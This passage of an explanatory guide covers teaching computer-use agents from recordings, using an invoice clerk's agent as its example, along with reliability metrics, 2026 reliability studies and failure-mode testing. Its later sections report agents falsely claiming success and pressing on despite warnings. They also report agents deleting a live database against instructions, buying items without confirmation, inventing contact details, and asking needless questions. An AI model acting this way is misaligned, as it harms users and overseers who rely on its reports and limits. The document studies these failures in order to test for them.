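The clerk can also wait for the next euro invoice and record herself entering it. If Claude recognizes the overlap with her existing skill, it proposes an update, and according to Anthropic's guide the card shows which skill the proposal is based on. If Claude misses the overlap, she would presumably get a second skill for entering supplier invoices, and the agent would have to choose between the two based on very similar descriptions. She should check whether the card proposes an update or a new skill before she clicks.

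A second recording shows where the currency field is and what she does with it, but it gives much less information about when to do it. Her two invoices differ in currency, but also in supplier, country, amount and perhaps language, and any of these differences could be the condition for the new steps. A model would probably guess the currency, but it would have less evidence about whether the steps apply to pounds or only to euros. Recording more euro invoices from German suppliers wouldn't resolve this ambiguity, but narration would, for example "I'm changing this because the invoice is in euros, and I'd do the same for pounds."

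Some earlier tools asked the user for the condition directly. PUMICE, a 2019 research prototype, automated Android apps. It built on SUGILITE, an older tool that learned phone tasks from a spoken request and a demonstration. A user could tell PUMICE to order an iced coffee if it was hot, and the agent would ask how to know whether it was hot. If the user answered that the temperature had to be above 85 degrees, it would ask where to find the temperature, and the user could demonstrate by opening a weather app. The user supplied the action, the test and the place to look separately. In the same exchange, the clerk would say "foreign invoices are different", then "the currency is not US dollars", then "the currency is next to the total on the PDF". She can give Claude or Codex all three without being asked, but questions from the agent would help, because people who know a job well tend to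 give only the first.

The other drawback is that she has to wait for an exception to come up. If 2% of invoices are foreign, she will see one every 50 invoices on average, and she has to remember to press record before she starts on it. The easiest time to record is when the agent has just stopped to ask about one.

### Generating alternatives

Developers can also have a model expand a small set of recordings. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) started with 312 recorded tasks, which two people produced in a single day at about three minutes each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first wrote out the reasoning that might lie behind each human action, then proposed nine alternative next actions for every recorded screen. With the human's action, this made ten examples per screen, or about 27,000 in total. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B on these examples and named the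 resulting agent PC Agent-E.

The success rate on 141 Windows tasks rose from 14.9% to 36.0%. Training on the human actions alone raised it only to about 17%, a 15% relative improvement, so most of the gain came from the generated decisions, which required no extra work from the people recording the demonstrations.

It is tempting to read the nine alternatives as nine ways of handling trouble. But nobody carried them out. Had one of them been a wrong click, the data would contain the click and not the screen that followed it. Every screen in the training set came from a person's successful run, and the researchers had already filtered out steps that showed errors. In DAgger's terms, PC Agent-E has more labels on the demonstrator's screens and none on its own. (UI-Mate's misaligned training examples vary something else, the written workflow that the model reads.)

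He and colleagues report better checking and self-correction after training, based on reading runs that included 50 in which PC Agent-E succeeded and the original model failed. Runs picked that way will tend to show the new model at its best. The improvement may still be real, since the prompt for reconstructing people's reasoning included a check on whether the previous action had worked, and PC Agent-E could have learned to make the same check. In the training data, however, the previous action would nearly always have worked. The gap between the two models also grew when they were allowed more steps, which could equally reflect better recovery or greater skill at long tasks. A direct test of recovery would start both models from the same screen after something had gone wrong.

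The results also provide little evidence about whether agents learn when to stop. The researchers removed impossible tasks from their Windows benchmark because a model can score well on them by declaring failure. OSWorld has 30 such tasks. The original model got 26 of them right and PC Agent-E got 19, while success on the possible tasks rose from 4.4% to 10.9%. The original model probably gave up too readily, so the drop isn't clear evidence that training did harm. But people completed all 312 training tasks, so the training included no example of a task the agent should refuse, such as the clerk's duplicate.

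### A branch for euro invoices

Suppose the clerk's company enters the foreign amount and lets the accounting program convert it. She decides to write the rule herself. Her addition might look like this:

- Before entering the amount, find the currency on the PDF.
- If it is US dollars, check that the currency field is set to USD and go on as usual.
- If it is euros, set the currency field to EUR and enter the amount as printed. Do not convert it. Then continue with attaching the PDF.
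- If it is any other currency, or the PDF doesn't make it clear, save a draft and ask me.
- Before pressing Submit, check that the amount and the currency both match the PDF.

The condition is the invoice's currency. The supplier's country isn't a reliable substitute because a German company may bill in dollars, and neither is the symbol, because a Canadian supplier's "$" may mean Canadian dollars. The second line is needed if the form remembers the last currency used. Without it, the new branch could break the ordinary route, because the first dollar invoice after a euro one would be entered in euros.

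She should therefore test more than the euro invoice, using a test company or telling the agent to stop just before Submit:

| Test invoice | Correct result | What a failure would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars, like the recorded one | USD, no question | The edit broke the ordinary route |
| 1,200 euros | EUR, 1,200 | The branch doesn't work |
| Dollars, straight after the euro invoice | USD | The currency carried over |
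| Dollars, from a German supplier | USD | The agent is using the country |
| Pounds | Draft and a question | The agent stretches the euro rule |

Anthropic recommends testing after each significant change to a skill, and Cheng and colleagues suggest rerunning representative tasks whenever the skill or the model changes.

The ordinary row deserves the most runs. Let $f$ be the share of foreign invoices, $g$ the improvement in the agent's success on them, and $d$ the loss on ordinary ones. The change in overall success is

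$fg - (1-f)d$

If 2% of invoices are foreign and a branch raises success on them from zero to 90%, the agent handles 1.8 more invoices in every hundred correctly. A loss of just under two percentage points on dollar invoices would cancel that gain. Ten clean test runs on dollar invoices would be good evidence against a serious break, because an edit that spoiled one invoice in five would pass all ten only 11% of the time. But an edit that spoiled one in 50 would pass 82% of the time, so the clerk can't rule out a small loss this way and is better off leaving the wording of the ordinary steps alone. Counting invoices also gives every error equal weight. If the new failures are needless questions and the old ones were wrong payments, she may gladly accept the trade.

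### When the list of exceptions gets long

After a year of this, the skill might have 20 such rules. Some will be out of date, such as the one that sends queries to Dana, who has left. Others will conflict. "Harlow Paper's terms are always 30 days" and "take the payment terms from the PDF" give the same result until a PDF from Harlow lists 60 days. Twenty rules make $20 \times 19 / 2 = 190$ pairs, and nobody will check them all before adding another rule. When two rules conflict, the agent may follow whichever it happens to weigh more heavily, and that may vary from day to day.

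Better organization solves some of this. BrowserBC merges two skills if their purpose, preconditions, steps and results are compatible, and keeps them separate if they apply under different conditions or contradict each other. It can also mark two procedures as incompatible in the same situation. The clerk could similarly state when each rule applies and delete the old rule when she writes its replacement. Anthropic's guide suggests moving material that applies only in specific scenarios to a separate file, which the main skill mentions. That keeps the ordinary procedure short, but the agent then has to recognize when it needs the file.

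An agent that is allowed to depart from a rule can use the screen to correct outdated rules about the interface, but not outdated rules about whom to ask. Jiang and colleagues' agent succeeded on 81.4% of the 258 browser tasks when it could override its skill, and on 77.5% when it had to follow the skill regardless of what the page showed. The difference is about ten tasks, so this is only modest evidence that being able to override the skill helps.

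A more radical answer is to stop listing exceptions and describe the ordinary case instead. The clerk could write that the agent may press Submit only if all of these hold, and must otherwise save a draft and ask:

- The document is an invoice, and nothing in the email changes or withdraws it.
- The supplier's full name on the form matches the PDF.
- The currency is US dollars, or euros entered under the euro rule.
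- The invoice number doesn't appear among this supplier's past invoices.

This general stop condition covers pounds, yen and credit notes without naming any of them. It also covers the duplicate, because the fourth line tells the agent to check past invoices, which adds a few steps each time. If the company starts to buy in Switzerland and nobody updates the description of the ordinary case, the agent will ask a question, whereas an outdated list of exceptions may let a wrong bill through.

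The four lines don't cover everything. An invoice with a new bank account number satisfies all of them and may well be a fraud. The clerk could add "or if anything else looks unusual", but then she is relying on the model to judge what is unusual, and it may miss cases or ask needless questions. A specific condition works better because it defines what the agent should look for, but someone has to think of it.

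She can tell which exceptions deserve a branch by how often the agent asks about them. If answering a question costs $2, as assumed earlier, and writing and testing a branch takes $40 worth of her time, the branch pays for itself after 20 questions. At 50 invoices a week, 2% of them in euros, that takes about five months. If an exception comes up only once a year, she can keep answering the question each time.

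## Why can success on routine runs mislead, and how are failure modes tested?

An agent can enter 97% of a company's invoices correctly and still make most of its mistakes on the few unusual ones. Take 1,000 invoices, of which 950 are routine and 50 are exceptions such as duplicates, foreign currencies and expired logins. The agent gets 99% of the routine invoices right and 60% of the exceptions:

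| | Invoices | Success rate | Expected successes | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 950 | 99% | 940.5 | 9.5 |
| Exceptions | 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 97.05% | 970.5 | 29.5 |

Exceptions account for 5% of the work but 68% of the failures. A clerk who tested the agent only on ordinary invoices would expect about ten failures per thousand, but would see about thirty once exceptions were included.

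The rates are invented, and the answer depends on them. At these rates, an extra percentage point of success prevents 9.5 failures on routine invoices but only half a failure on exceptions. Exceptions offer the bigger total gain only because the agent can improve by 40 points on them and by just one point on routine invoices.

### When exceptions cost more than routine errors

Failures also differ in cost. If the agent gets stuck and says so, the clerk finishes the invoice by hand, which might cost $5 of her time. A silent failure, where the agent reports success and nobody checks, might cost $200. An agent that doesn't recognize an exception will often reach the confirmation screen as usual, so assume that 70% of its failures on exceptions are silent, compared with 20% of its routine failures:

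| | Visible failures | Silent failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 7.6 | 1.9 | $418 |
| Exceptions | 6 | 14 | $2,830 |

Exceptions now account for 87% of the cost. If the agent stopped and handed over all 20 exceptions it couldn't manage, they would cost $100, about a quarter of the cost of the routine failures. The agent would be much cheaper to use, even though it would get no more exceptions right and its success rate would still be 97.05%.

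In general, let $f$ be the share of cases that are exceptions, $x$ and $r$ the failure rates on exceptions and routine cases, and $C_x$ and $C_r$ the average cost of a failure of each kind. Exceptions dominate the total cost when

$f\,x\,C_x > (1-f)\,r\,C_r, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \dfrac{x}{r}\cdot\dfrac{C_x}{C_r} > \dfrac{1-f}{f}$

In the example, the right-hand side is 19. The agent fails 40 times as often on exceptions, and each of those failures costs about 3.2 times as much, so the left-hand side is about 129.

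The condition can easily fail. Suppose the only exceptions are two invoices in every thousand that arrive in an old file format the agent can't open. The agent stops on both and the clerk types them in, at a total cost of $10. The other 998 invoices have the same 1% failure rate and the same mix of visible and silent errors as before, so their failures cost about $439. Halving the routine error rate would save around $220, more than 20 times the $10 that perfect handling of the exceptions could save.

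Two agents with the same overall success rate can therefore cost very different amounts. The agent in the first table averages 97.05%, and so does one that gets 97.5% of routine invoices and 88.5% of exceptions right. At the same cost per failure, the second agent's mistakes cost about $1,860 per thousand invoices, compared with $3,248 for the first. Yet the first agent would score higher in a trial on routine invoices alone, 99% to 97.5%.

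### Success once and success every time

An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k to measure this. Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of the $k$ runs succeeds. Pass@k is useful when someone can pick out the good result afterwards, as programmers can by running tests on code.

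Two agents could each have a 90% success rate across ten kinds of invoice. The first has a 90% chance of success on every kind, while the second always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth. If each agent processes every kind ten times, the first would succeed every time on about 35% of the kinds, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, and the second on 90%.

The clerk's agent enters each real invoice only once, so if the ten kinds are equally common, it gets one in ten wrong either way. The steady agent is still easier to manage, because she can find the kind it fails on and enter those invoices herself. But if the tenth kind is the euro invoice and nobody tests it, the steady agent will get every euro invoice wrong even if its pass^k is high.

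To estimate pass^k, a tester runs a task $n$ times, counts the successes $c$, and works out what share of all possible groups of $k$ runs contain only successes:

$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of}\ \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$

If an agent succeeds in four of five runs of a task, four of the ten possible groups of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 for that task is 40%.

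According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), this estimate is valid when earlier attempts don't change the outside world for later ones. A clerk who enters the same invoice five times in the live accounts breaks that condition, because attempts two to five are duplicates. She needs a test set of accounts that she can restore after every run.

When Yao and colleagues published their test, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in an average run, but only about 25% of them in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard and the runs independent, it would have completed only about 2% in all eight. The model must therefore have succeeded reliably on some tasks and only some of the time on others.

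### What reliability studies found in 2026

Newer models do better, but the gap remains. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims, with 20 runs per task. The agents called the business systems directly instead of working through a screen. A run passed only if it made every required change to the records and no others. These are the results for three of the models:

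| Model | Average success | Success in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 succeeded on every attempt at more than twice as many tasks as Kimi-K3, although its average was only about nine points higher. Qwen solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, so a single success would have been poor evidence that it could do a task reliably. Many failed runs ended normally, after the agent made valid changes to the records. A log of only crashes and error messages would have missed these failures.

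Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured the same gap in agents that do work through a screen. With GPT-5, the agent framework Agent S3 solved about 78% of OSWorld tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% every time. The researchers then looked for causes. They made cosmetic changes to the desktop, and separately rewrote the instructions to spell out what counts as success. The percentages below give the average success rate, then the share of tasks solved in all three runs:

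| Model | Original | Cosmetic changes | Clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 / 61.2 | 67.5 / 55.7 | 73.1 / 67.3 |
| GPT-5 with Agent S3 | 57.6 / 45.4 | 56.1 / 41.6 | 68.1 / 57.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8 / 35.7 | 51.6 / 35.5 | 55.5 / 38.2 |

Harmless changes in appearance lowered Claude's average success rate by 2.7 points and the share of tasks it completed on every run by 5.5 points. Clearer instructions helped all three models, which is encouraging for anyone who writes a skill. However, the researchers wrote those instructions by consulting the programs that scored the tasks, and the clerk has no such program.

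The same study also suggests that skills drafted from earlier runs can make an agent less consistent, at least at first. When the researchers turned feedback on previous attempts into a plan for the next ones, Claude's all-runs success fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after one round, then recovered to 66.2%. GPT-5's rose from 57.6% to 65.1% over two rounds.

The broadest of these studies is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench that had passed a check for errors. Their twelve measures fall into four groups:

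| Group | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of every task | Success on repeated runs varied a lot, even for the newest models |
| Robustness | Simulated tool faults, changed data formats, reworded requests | Most models coped well with faults and formats, but rewording still hurt many of them |
| Predictability | Asked the agent afterwards how confident it was | Confidence matched average success better than before, but on GAIA it was no better at separating successes from failures |
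| Safety | A language model looked for broken rules and rated the harm | The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

Reliability improved only slightly overall in 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

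The results for faults look better than those of the screen-based anomaly tests described earlier, perhaps partly because a failed tool usually returns an explicit error, while a frozen window looks like any other window. The study also used only one agent setup per benchmark. Its consistency measure gives a task the score $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of successful runs, so an agent that fails every time, for example by entering every euro invoice in dollars, scores as highly as one that always succeeds.

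### Carrying on when the evidence says stop

None of those measures separates cases where the agent should continue from cases where it should stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of cases. Its agents analyze factory data in stages, and an early result determines whether the later stages make sense. For example, an agent shouldn't analyze a gauge's readings after finding that the gauge is unreliable. The two cases in a pair put the agent at the same point in the same workflow, and only the data differ.

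Across 13 models, agents made the right choice 92% of the time when they should continue, but 19% of the time when they should stop or change course. In 272 of the cases where the agent should have stopped or changed course, it had reported the warning value correctly, yet it still took the wrong route in 201 of them. Similarly, an invoice agent could notice a repeated invoice number and still press Submit.

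The 19% score is harsh because it counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent never uses the result. Experts who read a sample of the final reports judged that the agents had acted on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where they should have stopped or changed course, with a margin of error from 31% to 61%. These rates come from data-analysis tasks and don't carry over to invoices, but they are a strong reason to test both kinds of case.

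Peng and colleagues also tried telling the agents that stopping was acceptable. Twelve of the 13 still made the right choice in fewer than half of the cases where they should stop. The top-ranked agent improved from 23% to 79% on those cases, but its accuracy on cases where it should continue fell from 82% to 67%.

If the agent should continue in 95% of cases, that change lowers its overall accuracy from 79% to 68%, but it could still be an improvement. In 1,000 cases, the agent would wrongly continue 28 fewer times, saving $5,600 at the earlier figure of $200 per silent failure. It would make about 143 more mistakes on the ordinary cases, which would cost about $710 if all were needless stops at $5 each.

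### How little routine runs reveal about rare cases

A long record of success on ordinary work is weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent's true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. With a failure rate of 1%, 300 clean runs in a row would happen about 5% of the time, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. After 300 runs without a failure, the most one can say with 95% confidence is that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the limit is

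$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \dfrac{3}{n}$

Like the earlier guarantees, this limit holds only for the same mix of work.

An exception that affects one invoice in 500 has about a 55% chance of not appearing in 300 runs. In 5,000 runs, which take about two years at 50 invoices a week, it appears about ten times. Even if the agent handles all ten correctly, its failure rate on that exception could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is about 5% or less requires 59 cases without a failure. The clerk would have to wait for almost 30,000 invoices to see that many cases, but she could create the exception herself in 59 test runs.

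The 59 runs should use different invoices. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes between drawing tasks from the full range of work and repeating the same task. Running one euro invoice 59 times measures how consistently the agent handles that invoice. If the invoice shows "EUR 1,200", those runs won't show the clerk that the agent reads the German format "1.200,00 €" as one euro and twenty cents.

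Routine tests can also make a safeguard look useless. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes a computer-use agent that turns its own successful runs into small programs and replays them, checking the screen before every action. When Li removed those checks so that the programs ran blindly, the agent solved an average of only 0.67 fewer tasks out of 15 across three matched comparisons. Li suggests that this is because such short tasks rarely produce anything unexpected during a replay. A company that judged the checks by this result might drop them to save time, leaving the agent unable to notice a problem such as an expired login.

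### A test made of exceptions

Engineers deliberately provoke rare faults in machines instead of waiting for them, a practice called accelerated testing. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts this and other established methods to AI. One of these is failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and work out what causes each failure, how anyone would notice it, and what would prevent it or limit the damage.

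For the invoice agent, the list can start with the company's own records. Reversed and corrected bills in the accounting program show which mistakes people have already made, and old emails to suppliers show which invoices caused trouble. The clerk could also ask a colleague who has covered for her what questions he had while doing the work. These sources also give a rough frequency for each exception, which is needed to apply the cost condition.

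The next step is to create each exception in a test company and decide in advance whether the agent should finish, ask or stop. Pan and colleagues count justified escalation as reliable behavior, so a question can be the correct result. Here is a small version for the clerk, assuming her skill includes the rule for euros:

| Test case | Correct result | False completion to look for | Unwanted action to look for |
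|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dollar invoice | Finish without a question | A wrong supplier, number, date or amount | A change to any other record |
| Euro invoice | Finish without a question | A bill in dollars | A new default currency for the whole company |
| Invoice in pounds, with no rule | Ask, leaving a draft | A submitted bill | An entry in the exchange-rate table |
| Invoice already in the accounts | Ask | A second bill | A change to the earlier bill |
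| Email that withdraws its own invoice | Stop and explain | A submitted bill | A reply to the supplier |
| Login that expires at Submit | Ask for a sign-in, then finish | No bill, or two bills | A password reset |

The tester then looks at the accounts themselves, because the agent's closing message is one of the things on trial. Besides false completions, two other results need scores of their own:

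- Unwanted actions are changes the task didn't call for. They count even if the bill is correct.
- Needless questions are questions about invoices the agent should have finished alone, as a share of those invoices.

Combining the three scores would hide whether an agent asks too often or too rarely. An agent that asks about every invoice never makes a false completion but saves no work, while one that never asks looks perfect on ordinary invoices. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for testing agents in that industry, also keeps its measures separate and sets the minimum acceptable results before testing starts. The clerk might require no second bill in 60 tests with duplicates and no more than two needless questions in 100 ordinary invoices. If she sets those limits after seeing the results, she will be tempted to choose ones the agent has already met.

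Averages can also hide checks that the agent skipped. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines coverage as the share of required checks that an agent carried out before their deadline, which for an invoice is usually the moment before Submit. Suppose the agent must check the supplier, invoice number and amount on 100 invoices, and the currency on the five foreign ones. If it makes all 300 of the common checks but none of the five currency checks, its overall coverage is 98%. Reporting coverage separately for each type of check would show 0% for currency. Coverage still doesn't measure how well the agent made the checks.

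OpenAI's *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* recommends writing down what success means before writing the skill, covering the outcome, steps, style and efficiency of the run. Testers should check the record of what the agent did as well as the final result, and look for files it shouldn't have left behind. They should also include requests that should not trigger the skill. For the clerk, one such request might be "Find last month's invoice from Harlow Paper", which should not lead the agent to enter a new bill.

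The guide covers coding skills, and its example sets up a small web app, so a program can check the result by testing whether a file exists. The clerk would instead have to compare bills in the accounting program, perhaps by exporting the list before and after each run. According to the guide, 10 to 20 test prompts are enough to catch a skill that has got worse. That is reasonable for detecting large changes, but 20 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%, so she would want many more runs to test for duplicate payments. The guide's most useful advice for her may be to turn every correction made by hand into a new test, so that the same mistake can't return unnoticed.

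Before failure testing, a new skill should pass one ordinary run from a clean start. Some of the programs in *PreAct* replayed every step and still left the task undone. One filled in a contact form and pressed Save, but no contact appeared on the phone. When Li kept only programs that had passed a fresh run, confirmed by the benchmark's own checker, the agent solved 1.2 more Android tasks out of 15 in the second round than in the first, compared with 1.4 fewer when Li kept every program. PreAct replays an agent's own runs rather than a person's, but a skill drafted from a recording of a person can also be faulty from the start.

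Test results also go out of date. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim covers only the exact system tested, so a new model, tool or line in the skill means repeating the affected tests.

The main weakness of such a test is that it contains only the exceptions somebody listed. If she wrote both the skill and the tests, a rule she forgot will be missing from both. A colleague can write some of the test cases without reading the skill. She can also pick a few finished invoices at random each week and compare them with their PDFs, which is slow but can reveal mistakes nobody thought of.

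### What has gone wrong in use

Users have reported many failures of these kinds. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, collected 221 Reddit posts about agents that operate a screen and interviewed 14 people who had used them. Some of the failures were easy to see:

- An agent got stuck in pop-up windows.
- Another kept opening and closing a settings menu, looking for an item it couldn't find.
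- One user waited over two hours for a task that would have taken three minutes by hand.

Others were silent or did damage that nobody could undo:

- An agent ordered two items without telling the user.
- An agent looking up flights chose the 18th and 27th instead of the 19th and 26th.
- One invented contact details, including email addresses.
- Another clicked a button that stopped a long screen recording, and the footage was lost.

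The wrong dates most resemble the clerk's euro invoice, because a plausible but wrong value doesn't cause an error message. The agents also had the opposite fault of constantly asking for confirmation, which some users found so slow that they might as well have done the task themselves.

The study can't show how common any of this is. The researchers' search terms included "mistake" and "fault", the accounts come from the users themselves, and some posts describe events that users feared but that hadn't happened, such as an agent deleting a whole disk. Pan and colleagues point out more generally that incident reports help identify causes but don't give failure rates unless someone also records how much the system was used.

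Rabanser and colleagues cite 2025 press reports of two more serious cases. An AI assistant from Replit, a coding service, deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, an early computer-use agent, bought something without the user's confirmation. Pan and colleagues mention a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which cited works that don't exist and included an invented court quotation. That failure was in generated text rather than in an agent's use of software, but it also looked like finished work.

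None of these cases involved an agent taught by a user's recording. The Reddit study predates both OpenAI's and Anthropic's recording features, and the 2026 reliability studies gave their agents written instructions or plans. The cases therefore provide no failure rate for demonstration-taught agents at work, on either routine tasks or exceptions. To measure one, a company would have to log every invoice its agent handled, mark which ones were exceptions, and check a sample of the invoices the agent reported as done.
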